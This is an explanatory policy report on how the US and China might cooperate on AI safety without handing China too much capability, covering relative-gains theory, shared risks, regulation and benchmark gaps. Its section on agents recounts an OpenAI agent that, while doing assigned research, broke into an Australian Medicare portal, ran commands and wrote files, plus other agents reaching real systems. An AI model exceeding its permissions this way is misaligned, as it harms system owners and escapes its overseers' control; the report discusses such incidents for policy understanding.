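# US-China AI policy: reducing shared risks without strengthening China's AI too much

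## Why do the two aims pull against each other?

US policy toward China on artificial intelligence (AI) has two aims. The US government wants Chinese AI to be safe, because accidents and misuse cross borders, and it wants American AI to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed both aims in a television interview in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he praised an agreement with China to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements are consistent, but the aims conflict when a step toward one sets back the other.

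Ten days before that interview, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Americans may soon have to decide, if the Chinese delegation asks, whether to show it how American experts find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

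Such a test can consist of questions that a would-be attacker would need answered, or of a trial that compares how well novices do a task with and without the model. Either way, the testers have to get the best possible performance out of the model, because a poor score proves little if the prompting was clumsy.

Sharing these tests with Chinese developers can make Americans safer. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a developer in Hangzhou learns before release that its model gives good advice on culturing a pathogen, it can fix the fault. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that such tests draw on sensitive national-security information that could leak to the other party. A good list of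 questions shows which steps American scientists think are hard. The methods used to draw out a model's abilities during testing can also make it better at ordinary work.

How much sharing gives away therefore depends largely on the level of detail. Telling Chinese officials that American companies run such tests gives away nothing, because the companies already say so in public, but handing over the questions and prompting methods gives away a good deal. The difficult requests are for details between these two levels.

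### The developers and the officials

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American developers of frontier models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese ones. All of them depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after chips for this. The capability lead is the time between the release of the best American systems and the arrival of Chinese systems that match them. Chinese systems tend to catch up some months later, as Brundage and Werner (2025) observed in *America First Meets Safety First*.

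Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. This makes the two countries' AI industries harder to separate than the rhetoric suggests. In the autumn of 2026, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, while Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) draws this contrast.

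On the American side the Commerce Department administers the chip export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The same department houses the government's main body for testing AI models, which began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Under its first name that body wanted good safety practice to be "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible", a phrase quoted in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Both aims therefore live in one department, and a third party, Bessent's Treasury, has led much of the talking to Beijing. Bessent has had to play down differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. The White House science office has its own worry, which is that talks might "drift toward global governance",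 in the words of its director Michael Kratsios, quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

China spreads responsibility for AI across more offices. When the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. That list comes from Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce, which is not on that list, announced a new AI dialogue, which it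 described as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue covers Track 2, among experts, and Track 1.5, where officials join informally. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 series on AI and national security for years, and one of its more useful products is a shared glossary of AI terms. Nothing agreed at these unofficial meetings is binding. Camp and Bachman found that they also draw mostly on people from foreign policy and military backgrounds, with few technical experts. This is a handicap for a request like the one about biological tests, because it takes a specialist to know which details are harmless.

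### Absolute and relative gains

People usually judge a bargain by its absolute gains, meaning whether each party is better off than it would have been without the bargain. By that standard, American experts should share a test whenever sharing it makes Americans safer. Relative gains are the change in one party's position compared with the other's. A government that cares about relative gains can turn down a deal that would have left it better off.

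The classic statement is Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco was defending realism, the school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states to protect them. In that condition a partner that grows faster today may be a danger later on. Grieco concluded that a state will refuse an arrangement, leave it or cut back its part in it if the state believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. (Lieshout quotes the passage in a critique of the argument.)

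Grieco also put the idea into a formula. Let *V* be a state's own gain from a deal, *W* its partner's gain, and *k* a number for how much the state minds a gap between the two. The deal is then worth

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to that state. Now apply this to the biological test. Better testing in China lowers a shared risk, a harm from AI that both countries would suffer from and neither can prevent alone. Call the value of that reduction *R*, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both. Suppose Chinese developers also pick up something that makes their models more capable, worth *S*. This is capability spillover, a gain in a rival's AI capability that is a side effect of cooperation on safety. The American gain is *R*, the Chinese gain is *R* + *S*, and the formula reduces to

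*U* = *R* − *kS*

Both countries enjoy the safety benefit, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Only the spillover, *S*, counts against the deal, multiplied by how much Washington minds it, *k*. If the reduction in shared risk, *R*, is 4 and *S* is 1, a government with a *k* of 2 accepts the deal and a government with a *k* of 5 rejects it, even though the facts are the same. China's advantage is excessive when *kS* is larger than *R*, meaning that its gain in AI capability relative to the United States outweighs the reduction in shared risk.

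Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the two countries may well value *R* differently. The formula still helps separate disagreements about *S*, which is partly a technical matter, from disagreements about *k*. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, this means *k* has no upper limit, so no safety benefit could justify any spillover. But Bessent was also pressing Chinese officials that month to set up a channel for warnings of AI incidents, which suggests that his actual *k* is lower.

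Robert Powell, another political scientist in the same debate, argued that a state's concern for relative gains, and so the size of *k*, depends on whether its partner could use the extra gain against it, above all by force. Even modest gaps can wreck cooperation if war would do little enough damage to be a realistic option, but states can focus on their own gains if war would be too destructive to contemplate. That should lower *k* for two nuclear powers. This is only partly reassuring, because a more capable AI model is also useful for things well short of war, and the Chinese models Bessent complained about were being used in cyberattacks.

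Duncan Snidal also narrowed the realist claim. He found that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Beijing has a reason to test its own models for biological danger whether or not Washington does the same, because a pathogen made with the help of a Chinese model could kill people in China. Such testing therefore does not look much like a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge to stop training larger models looks far more like one, since each government might prefer that only the other stopped.

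Snidal also argued that the problem fades when there are more than two competitors. Mosher (2003) disputed this in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that the analysis rested on two inaccurate assumptions. This dispute matters less for frontier AI than it would for steel, for example. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the United States and China as the two countries building the world's most advanced systems, which is close to the two-actor case, where Snidal and Grieco agree.

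Relative gains should matter least when the danger comes from a third party. Terrorists and criminal groups threaten both countries, and stopping them "does not require broad trust", says Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, in an interview before the Beijing summit of May 2026 (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, similarly calls misuse by such groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Brundage and Werner add that, for the most severe risks, the two countries also share an interest in human survival. In their account, American and Chinese interests diverge between these two extremes, over who gains power from AI and how much.

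Chinese officials also have to consider relative gains. Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States is ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). President Xi Jinping has given different reasons, saying that he wants to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). After the Geneva talks, China's public account criticised American "restrictions and pressures" in AI. Chan expects Xi to want a limit on such measures, so that competition does not turn into a wider effort at containment. China has also long preferred that rules for AI be made at the United Nations. Beijing could easily see a safety standard drafted by the leading country, while that country is withholding chips, as another way of keeping the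 lead.

### Safety cooperation, trade and agreed limits

People who speak of "working with China on AI" may have quite different activities in mind, and these could strengthen China by different routes.

Cooperating on AI safety gives the other side knowledge, and the United States cannot take back what it has explained. How much knowledge it gives away depends on the form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties pursue agreed goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Testing a model jointly may require privileged access to the model and the systems around it, while two governments that test their own models against similar guidelines need far less from each other. Chan's proposals are mostly modest: nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency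 hotline. A hotline would reveal almost nothing about how to build AI, but examples of the prompts attackers have used would reveal somewhat more.

In technology trade, the buyer is paying for a gain in capability. This is most obvious with chips, but it also applies to chipmaking equipment, access to American models and rented time in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product, and the Commerce Department had just moved to restrict the renting of computing power abroad. A government can stop future shipments but has little control over goods already delivered. A chip sale does not in itself make anyone safer, so its defenders have to point to other benefits, such as revenue, or to something that China would give in return.

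Agreed limits on AI development don't transfer knowledge or technology, so China could gain from them only if they bind the two countries unequally. If American laboratories stopped at some threshold and Chinese ones secretly carried on, the American lead would shrink. Limits therefore raise the question of verification, which means checking that the other side keeps a commitment without relying on its word. The design of the limit also matters. A common ceiling just above the best American model would leave China free to catch up, while a freeze of both countries at their current levels would keep China in second place, and Beijing seems unlikely to sign that. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions is also a limit, but on use rather than development, and Bessent maintained that competition over AI would not affect that agreement.

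*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice, with no arms-control bargaining and no negotiation over export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Keeping these issues separate is simple on paper but harder in practice, because the same officials handle both trade and AI safety. China's Commerce Ministry has put the AI dialogue under the same mechanism as tariff cuts, and Bessent handles both for the United States, so the officials asking for progress on safety are also the ones who could offer a trade concession in return. If they granted a chip licence in exchange for a promise to test models, the deal would strengthen China's AI a lot rather than a little, and the promise would have to reduce a great deal of risk to be worth it.

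## Which AI risks do both governments have reason to reduce?

A Chinese promise to test AI models benefits the United States only if the testing lowers a risk that Americans face and can't remove on their own. Some dangers raised in talks between the two countries don't meet that standard. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes sorting the dangers into misuse by people outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as lost jobs. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, takes these groups from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio (2026) chaired that scientific assessment, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations, including China.

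Four dangers fit the definition of a shared risk better than systemic risks do: cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists, AI agents that escape human control, and military accidents or misunderstandings. Xiao expects systemic risks to be the easiest subject to discuss because they are the least politically sensitive, but each government can protect children or retrain workers without the other's help.

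### Cyberattacks and biological misuse

Criminals in any country can attack a bank using an AI model from any other. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, reports "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers combine a language model with programs that security professionals wrote to test defences. The model is often a cheap open-weight one, or a commercial one to which someone is illegally reselling access, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The combination works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. Artex, the best-known program of this kind, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

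The NCSC also said, more reassuringly, that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, that the attacks were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The evidence is very recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. So far, AI has made attacks faster and more numerous but not more ingenious. The risk is still shared, because an automated attacker that costs almost nothing to run can keep searching until it eventually finds a server that somebody forgot to update, in either country.

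Both governments have said they want to stop non-state actors from misusing AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC in May 2026 that a protocol with China would "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In July the chair of China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai, called for cooperation against abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. In September Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

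The two governments' interests diverge on state hacking. The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups also use Artex, so sharing information about who uses it and how could expose one government's operators to the other. The Fudan researchers noted that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors kept this subject out of the discussion, which is probably why both sides found that emphasis acceptable. Xiao would go further and constrain governments as well as criminals, through voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and agreed categories of protected infrastructure.

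Each side also suspects the other's models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's advanced AI itself as a serious threat to US national security, partly because at least seven Chinese developers now release capable systems with open weights. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

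The two governments have less to disagree about when it comes to biological misuse of AI. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders, and neither government gains if a terrorist group makes one. Official Chinese documents were slow to address this danger. In 2024, the drafters of a Chinese AI safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, then removed the mention from a later draft. By September 2025, Chinese experts were warning in a national AI safety framework that extremists might acquire weapons knowledge from AI systems that look up outside documents while answering. They proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. A US executive order and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also cover malicious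 use of advanced AI.

Agreeing on remedies is difficult because Chinese developers win users around the world by releasing open-weight models, and users can remove the safeguards from these models. A strict rule against biological misuse would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

### Agents that slip out of control

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. On 19 June 2026, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of program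 files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

Emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the response was slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the Australian agency's inbox for public tips on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it.

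OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still criticised the company's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and that three other government systems may have been affected.

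The agent was doing research it had been asked to do, but it chose the means itself. This is good evidence that an agent can break into a foreign government's computers without any human intending it, and that the developer can fail to notice for weeks. It is weak evidence that an AI would resist its makers. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Xiao describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The people who contained it used an open model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company, to help them.

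All of these agents were American, so Chinese officials have as much reason to worry about laboratories in California as American officials do about those in Hangzhou. Neither government can inspect the other's laboratories.

The two leaders speak very differently about AI risks. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. Trump called AI fears a hoax in September 2026 and told the UN that the United States would encourage the technology rather than restrain it. His administration has been more cautious than his posts, and in the same month it agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings of serious incidents.

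Chinese and American interests diverge over how long developers should test agents, because longer testing delays release. They also diverge over what "human control" means. Sheehan and Singer point out that for the Chinese Communist Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. Washington has good reason to help Chinese developers stop an agent from breaking into foreign servers, but no reason to help them stop a chatbot from discussing the party's history.

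### Military accidents and misreadings

If the portal in the Medicare case had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company, and they could not have told from the server that no American had ordered it. Xiao fears that a false warning, a misclassified target or an unplanned cyber operation could look deliberate in the same way, and that a government with little time and little trust might retaliate.

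The two governments have agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they could use the incident channel to explain what happened in other cases. But a government can explain only what it knows, and companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap." In the Medicare case, the company itself needed almost two months to find the incident, so a hotline between the capitals would have gone unused during that time.

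The common interest is also narrowest here, even though the possible harm is greatest. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but they also want AI to make their forces faster and more effective. If either government explained honestly why a system failed, the rival's military would learn where that system is weak. The two governments are therefore more likely to cooperate by notifying each other that something has gone wrong than by explaining how it happened.

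### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines what the two countries' governments and companies write for readers at home, rather than summit speeches, which are partly meant for foreign audiences. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. It excludes international declarations.

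Researchers fluent in both languages read these texts line by line in the original. They marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI, then compared the two countries topic by topic. They graded the overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had clear differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases. Two researchers graded each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

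| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI itself to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models whose workings nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
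| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on subjects that require the least cooperation. A Chinese regulator, for example, can insist on reliable products without American help. Most of the dangers that cross borders fall under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement is only moderate and varies considerably by danger. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement about chemical and biological weapons, some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, and little recognition in China that AI's ability to persuade people is a danger. Both countries wanted to prevent the theft of model weights.

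Even on weapons, the documents describe different tests. A Chinese state-linked testing body put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much a model would help an attacker beyond what is already on the internet. A model could pass the content test by refusing forbidden questions and still give an attacker useful help in other ways. If the two governments exchanged test results without accounting for this difference, each could misread the other's results.

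The comparison is also partly out of date. Its account of US policy relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office in January 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that in September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Chinese documents have meanwhile paid more attention to catastrophic risks. Since 2024, the two governments have probably moved further apart on who should make the rules but closer on which dangers matter. This fits the recommendation of Siddiqui and colleagues that the governments concentrate on testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced AI away from non-state groups, and leave ordinary product safety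 to standards bodies.

### What China wants from cooperation

Beijing wants a share in writing the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The same conference produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contained detailed safety proposals but left it unclear who would carry them out, as Concordia AI noted in its *Special Edition* on the event. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

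A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, when the organisation had still not settled its leadership.

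WAICO is outside the UN system, though its founders pledged to follow the UN Charter and the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) connects the organisation with Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. Its attraction for poorer countries is practical. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes WAICO as a stronger voice for the Global South and mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries.

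China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* says that Chinese officials describe American controls on chips and models as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, and that WAICO's supporters present it as the open alternative. This conflicts directly with Bessent's goal of building "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spreading them abroad, which he described in an interview that Reuters reported and the Fudan University researchers quote. The two governments can still agree that a model should not explain how to make nerve gas, even while they compete over whose standard a country such as Indonesia adopts.

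The other aim is technology. The Fudan researchers call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They mean ordinary commercial access, without special terms. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Under its rules, the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. China wants to buy chips but doesn't want to depend on a supplier that can change the terms or stop deliveries.

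### What China does at home

China has binding rules on AI, and their main purpose so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Standards for labelling AI-generated content are also in force.

China's regulator has not hurried to add more binding law since it issued its rules on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law promises better monitoring and oversight but places no new duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

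The regulator works instead through a standards committee called TC260. In September 2025, this committee and the national computer emergency centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with contributions from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research institutes. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. For loss of control, for example, it suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warns that flaws in an open-weight model can spread to anything built on it, but does little more than call for better assessment.

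The framework isn't binding, but parts of it tend to become rules. Four months after version 1.0 appeared, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. It has since set up a working group for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026.

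Testing is less developed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks in February 2026 and later invited companies to sign up for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

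Chinese companies publish less about safety than their American rivals. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and test results. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that, by then, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits only American firms with fuller safety frameworks. It attributes their progress partly to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and finds that even these frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

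Chinese AI companies were changing their safety practices by the autumn of 2026. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot AI limited Kimi's help with offensive hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

### Doubts about each other's motives

Sceptics in Washington think China talks about safety to win relief from export controls, and they have some evidence. Beijing put the AI dialogue under its trade consultations, and Chinese scholars treat chips as the test of American good faith. Xiao asks Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and concedes that Beijing has not published clear objectives for the talks. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that official concern about safety was rising but still tied to geopolitical competition.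 A year later, Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice".

Chinese officials also address AI risks when foreigners aren't their main audience. The regulator released framework 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than wait a week for the UN General Assembly. At the UN, Chinese diplomats instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly instructions for the Chinese bureaucracy, although officials did publish an English translation. A government that cared only about appearances abroad would have little reason to draft technical standards for its own companies or to fund tests that embarrass them.

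Beijing's conduct over chips also fits badly with the simplest version of the sceptics' view, that it only wants relief from chip controls. If that were true, Chinese companies would presumably have rushed to buy H200s on whatever terms they could get.

China's domestic record is a better guide to its motives than anything said in negotiations, and it supports the reply more strongly for some risks than for others. Chinese drafters and testers have steadily done more to address criminal misuse and weapons knowledge. On loss of control, Xi has gone much further in his speeches than Chinese institutions have in their requirements for developers.

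If China fears AI-enabled terrorism for its own reasons, it will take many precautions against it anyway, and the United States would be foolish to offer chips in exchange for them. An American concession makes sense only for steps that China would not otherwise take, such as promptly warning a foreign government about a runaway AI agent.

Chinese observers in turn suspect that American officials use the language of safety to hold China back. Shortly before the talks resumed, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier. American officials debated whether Chinese firms had copied US models, and Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". During the Beijing summit, Anthropic argued in a report that advanced chips remained essential and warned that Chinese laboratories could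 use loopholes in the controls to narrow the gap. The Fudan researchers saw this as part of a debate in which Washington thinks only of keeping its dominance and preventing China from catching up.

The American domestic record is as mixed as the Chinese one. The orders of June 2026 call for evaluations of frontier models and treat AI security as a national security matter, which suggests the concern is real. But Biden's order did not outlast his presidency, and a Chinese negotiator has reason to wonder how long the new orders will last. Hours before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House had not published its own account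 by the next morning.

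## What would count as an excessive advantage, and how close is China?

Washington has to judge whether a deal's reduction in shared risk would be worth the help it gives Chinese AI. The answer depends on which of at least four measures it uses to compare the two countries: how many months Chinese models trail American ones on tests, how much compute each country has, how widely AI has spread through each economy, and what each country's armed forces and spies can do with AI.

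A policy can raise one measure of China's AI strength while leaving another unchanged. Suppose the Commerce Department licensed another 200,000 H200 chips for Chinese cloud companies, on condition that the chips only run existing models for customers. The best Chinese model would be no better the next day, so the gap in months would stay the same. But China's total compute would jump, and many businesses that had been short of capacity could start using AI. If one of the cloud companies also served the army, China would gain militarily too. Suppose instead that American experts taught Chinese developers the prompting methods they use in biological tests. China would gain no compute, but its models might do better on tests within weeks.

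Which measure to use depends partly on what kind of race this is. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the Biden administration saw a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration sees one with a winner. Losing a few weeks of lead could decide a race with a finish line, whereas in a race without one the country can make them up later. Werbach also cites a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, whose goal is for as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and American hardware. A chip sale to Alibaba achieves at least half of that goal, but it counts as a loss for the US if the measure is total compute.

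### Months behind on tests

In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The US government's figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing rivals' systems and the adoption of foreign ones. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent agency.)

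After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Averaging the raw scores would treat hard and easy tasks alike, so CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance *p* of solving the task then follows from

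ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It then compared the Chinese model's ability with the trend in American releases to estimate the model's lag in months.

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time.

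DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months, but the company chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them are not public, so developers would have found it hard to train on those two.

By June the gap had probably narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap varied widely between tests, as these scores (in percent) show. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to attack a computer.

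| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| High-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

In mathematics all four models score close to the maximum, so the test can no longer separate them. This is a reason to be wary of percentage gaps, which can shrink simply because the leading models have almost no marks left to gain. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was around 3%, according to China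 Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

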